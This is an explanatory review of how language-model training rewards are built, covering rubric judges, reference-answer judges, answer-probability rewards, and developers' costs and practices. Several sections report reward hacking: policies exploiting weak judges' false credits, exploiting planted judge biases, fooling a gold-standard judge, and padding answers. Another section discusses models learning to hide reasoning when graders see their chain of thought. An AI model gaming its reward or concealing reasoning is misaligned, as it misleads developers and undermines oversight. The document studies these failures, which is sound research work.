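A judge with a reference answer only has to recognise one correct answer. This works for a question such as why ice floats, but not for a request for medical advice, where a good response has to get several things right. For such requests, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request. If a reference answer exists, they can also reward the policy without a judge, based on how probable that answer is given the policy's reasoning.

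### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave a language model each question with its reference answer and had it list the criteria, about seven or eight per question. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

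r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfall criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a mistake. A check against a reference answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

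In one of their examples, a patient who weighs 65 kg has severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented responses. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

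| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
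| Pitfall: leaves out the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The rewards are 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 for the full dose and 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 for the reduced one. A judge that only compared the recommended dose with the reference would give 0 and 1. The rubric gives some credit for a sound calculation and less than full credit for a correct dose without one, but it also narrows the gap between the rewards for dangerous and safe advice.

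The wording of a criterion can decide which response gets the higher reward. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", but the pitfall in this published example begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would give the 0.9 to the full-dose response, and the two rewards would swap. The example lists a weight of −1 for this criterion, which would fit the wording, but the experiments used the fixed positive weights.

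Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose weights, and it produced the best policies overall.

### How much a rubric adds

The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The scores, in per cent, come from 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. In every row the judge gave a single score from 1 to 10.

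| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A doctor's rubric | 34.8 |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 3.9 points lower, only 0.3 points above the judge with a reference answer and no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as significantly better than the reference-based judge. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%. So rubrics don't remove the need for reference answers, although a strong model can partly make up for their absence.

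Differences of about a point mean little here. Another of the paper's comparisons appears to use the same recipe as the last row, and there it scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls did not change that score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so the choice of weights may matter less than one would expect from the formula.

HealthBench also favours policies trained with rubrics, because it uses rubrics to score responses, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on medical questions from other sources, rubrics had a small advantage over a judge with a reference answer. They also report gains of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference. These gains are better evidence of improvement because the questions are multiple choice.

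Rubrics helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, adding rubrics raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, almost to the level reached with larger judges.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy's rubric score can rise without its responses getting better, either because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet or because the criteria leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in the scores came from the judging.

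Before training, the strong judge disagreed with the panel's majority on about 8% of criteria. The weak judge disagreed on 17% in medicine and 24% in science, mostly by accepting criteria that were unmet. These mistakes made up 10.3% of all its verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science. It must have accepted a higher percentage of the unmet criteria, since those were only some of the criteria it judged. If half the science criteria were unmet, for example, it accepted about 40% of them.

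Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures cover only new credits, which probably include many borderline criteria that the judge scores inconsistently, so they don't measure how much of the total reward was false.

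The difference also appeared in HealthBench scores. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6% and was still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. The bicarbonate rubric has such a criterion, which requires a response to show the steps to 780 mEq and then note the lower dose. A judge that overlooked the second part would raise the full-dose response's reward from 0.32 to 0.45. In another 35%, the judge acted as if the response had stated something it hadn't. In the remaining 29%, the judge gave credit for a related idea or for being on the same topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits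 as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

A policy can exploit such weaknesses only if it finds them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test bed for planting biases in a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment of this kind in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 updates.

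Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write as though the rubric were still in its prompt. With the weak judge, the gap was narrowest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the training reward kept rising to the end.

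### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

A better judge can't make up for an important criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows how training changed the ratings the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

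| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The researchers trace this pattern to the content of the rubrics. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way an answer could be false, misleading or padded. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell slightly. The responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

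HealthBench is a poor test for this problem because presence criteria make up 76.1% of its weight too. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall criteria made no difference to HealthBench scores, but a policy could have become wordier and less accurate without losing many points.

Compared with the weak judge, the stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. The evidence is limited because each configuration had one training run, the link between the rubrics' content and the decline is a correlation, and the preferences come from language models. Doctors or patients might give more weight to completeness than the panel did.

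### Judging without a reference or a rubric

Some tasks have no correct answer to compare with. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on such tasks, with scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge treated as the true reward. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges received rising training rewards, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold-standard scores. Those trained with non-reasoning judges still scored lower when the judges were given rubrics written by the gold-standard judge.

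This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose policy exploited a reasoning judge but not a direct-verdict one. However, high gold-standard scores don't prove that the responses were good. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies trained with reasoning judges had also learned to fool the gold-standard judge. One of these policies won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a language model. When no correct answer exists, the gold-standard score is also an opinion that a policy can learn to manipulate.

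In mathematics, researchers can withhold the reference answer from the judge and still test the policy objectively. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta did this in *RLLM*. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify couldn't check. Their strongest judge was Qwen3-32B, trained with the J1 method on 18,774 labelled responses from the policy. The table gives the policy's average accuracy (%) on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

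| Source of the reward | With reference answers | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 35.7 | – |
| general-verifier | 37.7 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.2 | 43.4 |

The trained judge was 92% accurate with the reference answer and 81% accurate without it, but the policies trained with each version did equally well. This matches the earlier finding that improving accuracy beyond a certain point may not produce a better policy. The rule did poorly because of the choice of problems. On 3,000 other problems with answers it could check, Math-Verify reached 39.6%, compared with 40.9% for the trained judge with reference answers.

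Judging without a reference requires a judge much stronger than the policy. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge, its accuracy without references rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%. The judge's training data also mattered. Versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge trained on other models' responses judged those responses well but didn't improve the policy.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

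Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a judge. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning but no final answer. A program appends the reference answer and runs the policy over the text once to read off the probability it gives to that answer:

R = π(y* | x, z)

Here π is the policy, x is the question, z is the reasoning and y* is the reference answer. Suppose that after sound reasoning about the three coin tosses, the policy gives "1/2" a probability of 0.8. With exact matching, the reward would be 1 in the 80% of attempts where the policy writes "1/2" and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.8 every time. If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards are equal on average, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples.

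The update reinforces reasoning that earns an above-average reward. It also makes the reference answer more likely after each piece of reasoning, in proportion to R, which limits how much the policy learns to give the correct answer after flawed reasoning. For example, if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the correct answer is six, the policy gives "6" a low probability. R is therefore small, and training does little to teach the policy to write "6" after that reasoning.

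Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions to compare VeriFree with a judge, general-verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, the models trained with VeriFree scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2%, and those trained with the judge scored 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%. The judge was at a disadvantage because its reward included a penalty of up to 0.5 for answers whose length differed from the reference, so a correct paraphrase could lose half its reward.

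### Why a correct paraphrase may earn too little

VeriFree computes the probability of a reference answer with several tokens by multiplying the tokens' probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses their mean instead. The table compares the two methods on the question about ice, with an invented three-token reference answer. Both responses reason correctly, but only one uses the vocabulary of the reference.

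| Correct reasoning in terms of | Token probabilities | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, like the reference | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.80 |
| Litres and weights | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.54 |

After reasoning about litres and weights, the policy would have started its answer with a different word, so it gives the reference's first token a probability of 0.01. Once the program has supplied that token, the policy gives the remaining tokens high probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities makes the second response's reward 77 times smaller than the first's, while averaging them makes it a third smaller. A good judge would give both responses a reward of 1.

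The product of the token probabilities is a worse reward when the reference answer is long, because a long answer is more likely to contain at least one improbable token. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, their policy's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

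The mean only partly solves the problem. If the other responses in a GRPO group reason in terms of density, the one about litres still gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the policy towards the reference's wording. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to the training data, which helped slightly, but they tested this on mathematics, where answers vary less than sentences do.

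The mean token probability can also stay high when the reasoning makes a decisive mistake. Suppose a 20-token reference answer says that ice is less dense than water, but the policy's reasoning concludes that it is denser. The policy may then give the token "less" a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.95, for a mean of 0.90. With reasoning that reaches the right conclusion, the mean might be 0.95. GRPO can magnify this difference, but it also magnifies chance variation in the probabilities of the other 19 tokens.

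Yu and colleagues subtract a baseline r′ from the reward and clip the result to between 0 and 1, where r′ is the mean probability the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning. A response with no reasoning then earns about 0, which should protect against the answers with no content that fool some judges. Because r′ is the same for every response to a question, subtracting GRPO's group mean would cancel it anyway, except where clipping at 0 changes a reward.

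### How well each reward separates right from wrong

To compare the rewards directly, Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. Every question had at least one correct and one incorrect response. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

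Suppose two of four responses are correct. AUC compares each correct response with each incorrect one, which gives four pairs, and counts a tie as half. A judge that accepts only one of the correct responses ranks two pairs correctly and ties the other two, so its AUC is 0.75. A probability reward might give the correct responses 0.80 and 0.54 and the incorrect ones 0.60 and 0.30. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is also 0.75, although it scores a wrong answer (0.60) above a correct paraphrase (0.54).

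| Reward | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| general-verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| RLPR | about 0.90 | slightly above general-verifier |

The figure of 0.90 comes from Gupta and Joshi. For a checker that gives only 0 or 1, AUC equals (1 + J) / 2, so the general-question results correspond to low values of J, 0.22 for the rule and 0.38 for the judge. The judge has only 1.5 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues attribute its errors partly to trouble parsing its output. A larger judge with soft rewards, which would produce fewer ties, might come much closer to RLPR. The comparison therefore shows only that answer probabilities can beat a small judge.

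The trained policies differ less than the AUC figures suggest. The next table gives average accuracy (%) on seven general and mathematical benchmarks after training on non-mathematical questions.

| Policy | Before training | Rule | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

General-Reasoner, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with general-verifier, scored 52.0%, but its training data was different. VeriFree scored 49.4% when Yu and colleagues reran it on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues had found VeriFree about as good as the judge or better, but they used Qwen3 models and other benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi note that the same probability-based method scores differently in papers that use different graders.

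### Which reward suits which question

If a question has a short answer that can be worded in only one or two ways, such as the name of a compound, the policy's probability for that answer is a reasonable reward, and the developer doesn't need a judge. In mathematics, a rule that parses expressions separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probability does. Yu and colleagues found that adding their probability reward to a rule-based reward on mathematics data raised the TheoremQA score by 4 points but lowered the Minerva Math score by 1.

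A judge with a reference answer is the better choice when a question has one correct answer that can be worded in many ways, as the question about ice does. This is especially true when the reference answer is long, because wording then has more influence on its probability. A developer with difficult problems but no reference answers can still use a judge, provided it is much stronger than the policy and trained on the policy's own responses.

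Rubrics suit requests whose answers must cover several points, such as medical advice. The evidence favours writing them from reference answers, using a strong judge, and comparing the trained policy with its starting model without using the rubric. Criteria that penalise false claims and padding should also help, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave testing this to future work. For creative writing and other tasks that depend largely on taste, people need to read some of the results, because even a gold-standard judge can give high scores to poor responses.

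A single training run can combine several rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

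## How far have developers replaced rules, and what does a judge cost to run?

Between January and April 2025, three Chinese developers published detailed reports on how they trained reasoning models. DeepSeek checked mathematics answers with rules, while Moonshot AI and ByteDance used judges. All three checked programs by running tests. These reports can't show how common judges have become since.

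### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. Policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes a lot of compute, and they complicate the training system.

A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge has a reference answer, as the collapsed runs of Huang and colleagues later showed. Retraining is a burden mainly when the judge has to change along with the policy, since a developer who prompts an existing language model doesn't have to train anything. But any judge complicates the system, because it needs its own memory and a program to read its verdicts.

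DeepSeek also limited its use of reward models for general requests. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek used a judge with reference answers to select training examples. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to each question in a large set, and the developers kept about 600,000 correct responses for fine-tuning. Until then, they had used only questions that a rule could check. They now added other questions, and for some of these the general model DeepSeek-V3 acted as the judge, comparing the response with the reference answer.

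A judge's mistakes do less harm when it selects fine-tuning data. Wrongly accepting a response adds one bad example to the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy could learn to exploit the mistake.

The published prompt requires an analysis before the verdict, so this was a reasoning judge. The prompt defines a correct response as one that fully agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, and an incorrect response as one with major errors. A response with the right answer and one minor error in its reasoning fits neither definition, so the prompt leaves that verdict to the judge.

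### Judges at Moonshot and ByteDance

Moonshot chose a judge for mathematics in the same month that DeepSeek published its reasons for avoiding one. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models, each trained on about 800,000 examples. One produced a score directly and was about 84.4% accurate. The other wrote out its reasoning first and was 98.5% accurate, and Moonshot used that one for training.

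Both figures come from manual spot checks of an unstated number of responses. If people checked 200, then 98.5% means three mistakes, and the true accuracy could be between about 96% and 99.5%. The gap between the two models is too wide to be due to chance unless the sample was very small.

ByteDance also built both kinds of judge, as *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes. Seed-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs YES or NO using human-written principles. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning, treating judging as another task with a known answer.

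| Judge | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 hand-labelled answers | Mistakes on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | over 98% | 82.7% | 79 |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | over 99% | 99.3% | 3 |

The 16.6-point gap on the hand-labelled answers is a poor guide to how much the two judges differ in ordinary use, because ByteDance picked answers that Seed-Verifier couldn't judge consistently. If such answers made up 5% of the total and the judges did equally well on the rest, Seed-Thinking-Verifier's overall advantage would be 0.05 × 16.6, or about 0.8 points. That would fit the small difference on the training examples.

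ByteDance reports that Seed-Verifier might accept 524,288 as a match for 2¹⁹ on one attempt and reject it on another, although the two are equal. Seed-Thinking-Verifier could calculate 2¹⁹ before deciding.

ByteDance also argues that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. The accuracy figures don't test this, because the labelled answers were not written to fool a judge. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning made their judge easier to exploit, but that judge was small and had learned by imitating its own written verdicts. ByteDance instead rewarded its judge for reaching the right verdict, so both claims could be correct for the judges they describe.

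It isn't clear how ByteDance divided the work between its two judges. The report names Seed-Verifier as the checker when describing the training data, but when describing the rewards it calls Seed-Thinking-Verifier's precise verdicts crucial to strong reasoning.

### Where rules and tests remain

The table shows where each developer's rewards came from in reinforcement learning. It leaves out the format and language rewards that DeepSeek added.

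| Task | Rules or tests | Judge with a reference answer | Reward model or judge without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek | Moonshot, ByteDance | |
| Physics and chemistry | | ByteDance | |
| Programming | DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance | | |
| Logic puzzles | DeepSeek, ByteDance | | |
| Writing and other open requests | | | DeepSeek, ByteDance |

Two of the three developers replaced rules with judges for mathematics, but none replaced tests for programming. Huang and colleagues describe rules as still the dominant choice in research on mathematical reasoning.

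Rules suit logic puzzles because a short program can check an answer exactly, often without a stored solution, as with a completed Sudoku. ByteDance collected 22 kinds of puzzle and wrote two programs for each, one to generate puzzles and one to check answers. The programs produced about 10,000 training puzzles, and for many kinds the developers could adjust the difficulty as the policy improved.

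On programming tasks, a judge that only reads the code has to predict what the code will do, while a test runs it. Plesner and colleagues came close to the results of real tests only with the larger of their two judges.

Tests can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an attacker making repeated attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Having language models write more tests does not easily solve this, because 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote in the same study were defective and rejected the correct repair.

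ByteDance used a different kind of judge for open requests, one that compares two responses and gives a YES or NO verdict, whose probability becomes the reward. ByteDance found that training was more stable with this judge than with a conventional reward model, particularly when the same run also included questions with definite answers. ByteDance suggests that the comparison produces fewer extreme scores, so the two kinds of reward conflict less. It used both a correctness check and a preference score for another class of training data.

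### Whether a judge should see the reasoning

OpenAI also uses language models, which it calls graders, to score responses during reinforcement learning, and these scores inform the reward. In some training of recent models, it accidentally let graders see the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, assessed OpenAI's account of the accident in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with its analysis.

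Developers read the chain of thought to check whether a model is cheating or pursuing something it shouldn't. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out whatever would lower the score. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders during reinforcement learning.

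DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. Its reward model for safety scored the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content anywhere in it.

A judge that compares a final answer with a reference doesn't need the reasoning at all, and its prompt is shorter without it.

### What judges add to training time

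Two groups measured how much longer training takes with a judge. Both trained 7-billion-parameter policies with a rule-then-judge cascade, and all the judges had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Study | Judge's output | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Verdict only (TinyV) | 6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning, then verdict | 25.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reasoning, then verdict (TinyV-Think) | about 200% |

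The last figure is an estimate. A run took 18.71 hours with TinyV and 53.73 hours with TinyV-Think. If TinyV made this run 6% longer, the rules alone would have taken about 17.7 hours. TinyV would then have added about one hour and TinyV-Think about 36. The policies trained with the two judges performed about equally well, so Xu and colleagues used TinyV, the direct-verdict judge, for their main experiments.

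It is unclear why one reasoning judge added so much more time than the other. Xu and colleagues chose questions on which rules had already rejected correct answers, so their judge probably had more work to do. The length of the judges' reasoning and how each system divided its processors between policy and judge could also make a large difference.

A developer could spend the extra time on more updates with the rules alone. That would have been a worse use of it for Huang and colleagues, because the judge-trained policy's lead of about two points didn't shrink with further training. More data wasn't an obvious substitute either. An earlier policy, trained with rules on a tenth as many questions, averaged 53.2% on the same six benchmarks, and the larger, harder dataset added only 1.8 points, less than the judge did.

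### How the number of judge calls grows

The number of judge calls per update in a cascade is

C = Q × G × (1 − a)

where Q is the number of questions, G is the number of responses to each, and a is the share of responses that the rules accept. Xu and colleagues used 128 questions and eight responses to each, or 1,024 responses per update. If the rules accept half of them, the judge receives 512.

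In the next table, one part of this set-up changes at a time. Unless stated otherwise, the judge reads a 200-token prompt and writes a one-token verdict.

| Set-up | Judge calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 512 | 102,400 | 512 |
| Twice as many questions, or twice as many responses to each | 1,024 | 204,800 | 1,024 |
| No rules before the judge | 1,024 | 204,800 | 1,024 |
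| Judge also reads 3,000 tokens of reasoning | 512 | 1,638,400 | 512 |
| Judge writes 500 tokens instead of one | 512 | 102,400 | 256,000 |

Reading the policy's reasoning involves more tokens, but the judge probably takes longer to write its own reasoning because a language model can process a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time. Xu and colleagues went through 5,000 questions 12 times, which would require about 240,000 judge calls with the starting set-up. At 500 tokens per verdict, the judge would write about 120 million tokens.

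When a judge compares every pair of responses in a group, doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of calls. For 128 groups, this takes 128 × 28 = 3,584 calls with eight responses per group and 128 × 120 = 15,360 with 16. Rubrics also require many calls if the judge checks each criterion separately. Checking eight criteria for each of 1,024 responses takes 8,192 calls, and no rule can settle the easy cases first.

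A cascade sends fewer responses to the judge as the policy improves. If the rules accept 20% of responses early in training, the judge receives 819 of the 1,024. When they accept 60%, the judge receives 410. The judge therefore handles the most responses on difficult questions, where rules also miss the most correct answers.

A judge can delay training in ways that token counts don't measure. GRPO needs all the rewards in a group before it can calculate any of the advantages. If 511 verdicts arrive within five seconds and the judge reasons about the last response for a minute, the update may have to wait the full minute. A strict limit on the judge's output prevents this, but some responses may then get no verdict. The system can also start judging each response as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still writing others. ByteDance's training system lets responses finish at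 different times in a similar way, and *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that this made each training cycle three times as fast. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much delay the judge would otherwise have caused. According to the report, the reasoning judge also uses significant GPU resources.

The percentages from small experiments may not apply to large ones. Xu and colleagues limited the policy's responses to 3,072 or 4,096 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. If responses become ten times as long but the judge still reads only the final answer, the policy's computation grows at least tenfold while the judge's stays the same, so an overhead of 6% could fall below 1%. If the judge reads the whole response, its computation grows too, and the overhead may not fall at all.

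A developer can also pay for verdicts from a commercial model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a verdict from GPT-4o cost about 0.21 cents without written reasoning and 0.33 cents with it. At those prices, marking all 5.3 million responses in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would cost about $11,000 or $17,500. These estimates assume that the judge receives only a short final answer. Marking R1-Zero's full responses, which were often thousands of tokens long, would cost far more.

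Training a small judge avoids the charge per verdict but adds the cost of labeling its training data. To label data for TinyV, Xu and colleagues collected about 452,000 verdicts from two larger models, nearly twice as many as the judge would give in the whole run in the example above. They also generated synthetic examples, which language models had to label too. The judge can be reused, so this cost matters less to a developer who plans many runs.

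### Keeping the judge fixed

To repeat an experiment, researchers need the same judge, prompt, output limit and decoding method, as well as the program that turns the judge's output into a reward. Changing only the prompt or the output limit can alter a judge's accuracy or recall by roughly 15 points.

Saving the parameters of an open judge model is simple apart from the storage it takes. A developer who pays for a commercial judge depends on the provider to keep the same version available. If the provider replaces it, the developer can still read the old verdicts but can't repeat the run, because the policy would write different responses that the old judge could no longer grade.

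Even a saved judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, as Seed-Verifier did on the answer 2¹⁹. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of this variation but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. An answer that the judge used to accept half the time may now fail every time.

Rule-based checkers also need fixed settings. Xin's test showed how much Math-Verify's verdicts depend on its settings, so reporting only that a run used Math-Verify is not enough. But such a checker is a small program that gives the same result on every run once the developer has recorded its version and settings.

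Keeping the checker the same doesn't make a training run repeatable. ByteDance notes that the scores of two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points, so a fair comparison between a rule and a judge needs several runs with each. Xu and colleagues used eight GPUs, and one run with TinyV took about 150 GPU-hours. Three runs with the judge and three without would therefore take nearly 900 GPU-hours. Few of the studies that compare trained policies repeated their runs this way.

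A fixed judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A reference answer should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers therefore have to retest the judge on new responses even if the judge stays the same. Labeling a test set the size of ByteDance's, which has 456 answers, takes about 15 person-hours if two people each spend one minute on every answer.

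Updating the judge during training makes a run harder to repeat. With a method such as *Cooper*, which updates the judge after every policy update, a developer who wants to repeat the run must either save many versions of the judge or repeat its training exactly.

### The labour that rules require

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but Huang and colleagues describe writing a comprehensive set as slow work that requires knowledge of the subject. A new subject needs new rules, for example to recognise equivalent chemical names or units. A judge may need only a new prompt and a new set of labelled answers to test it on.

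The roughly $11,000 needed to mark the R1-Zero run with GPT-4o might pay a software engineer for about a month. If writing rules for a new subject took much longer than that, a judge would be cheaper for a single run. For ordinary mathematics, however, developers can use existing open-source rules, which cost almost nothing to run, while a judge has a small running cost.

Developers can also change the questions so that rules can check the answers. This takes work too, and some of it is still needed with a judge. ByteDance had a judge but still rewrote some mathematics problems so that their answers would be whole numbers. It also turned multiple-choice questions into written-answer questions to prevent the policy from earning rewards by guessing. At Moonshot, Du and colleagues also used a judge but still left out question types that are easy to guess or hard to check, such as multiple-choice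 questions and proofs.

Developers who use a judge still need to find wrong reference answers. ByteDance had strong reasoning models answer each question several times. If their answers agreed with one another but not with the reference, or if the models disagreed with the reference after very little reasoning, ByteDance had human experts check the reference. This limits the experts' work to a small part of the data, but it can miss a wrong reference when the models make the same mistake as the reference.

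This cleaning reduced several hundred thousand problems to 100,000, more than 80% of them in mathematics. Some of the removed problems were too easy, and others had unclear or incomplete wording. A developer using rules would have had to do most of the same work. Using a judge mainly spared ByteDance from writing rules for the remaining answers.

Tests for programs also take work to prepare. DeepSeek used a language model to write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. ByteDance kept only problems that came with a full description, a set of tests and a script to check the output. It couldn't submit programs to the official competition sites during training, so it built its own system to run them and confirmed that the results closely matched the official ones.
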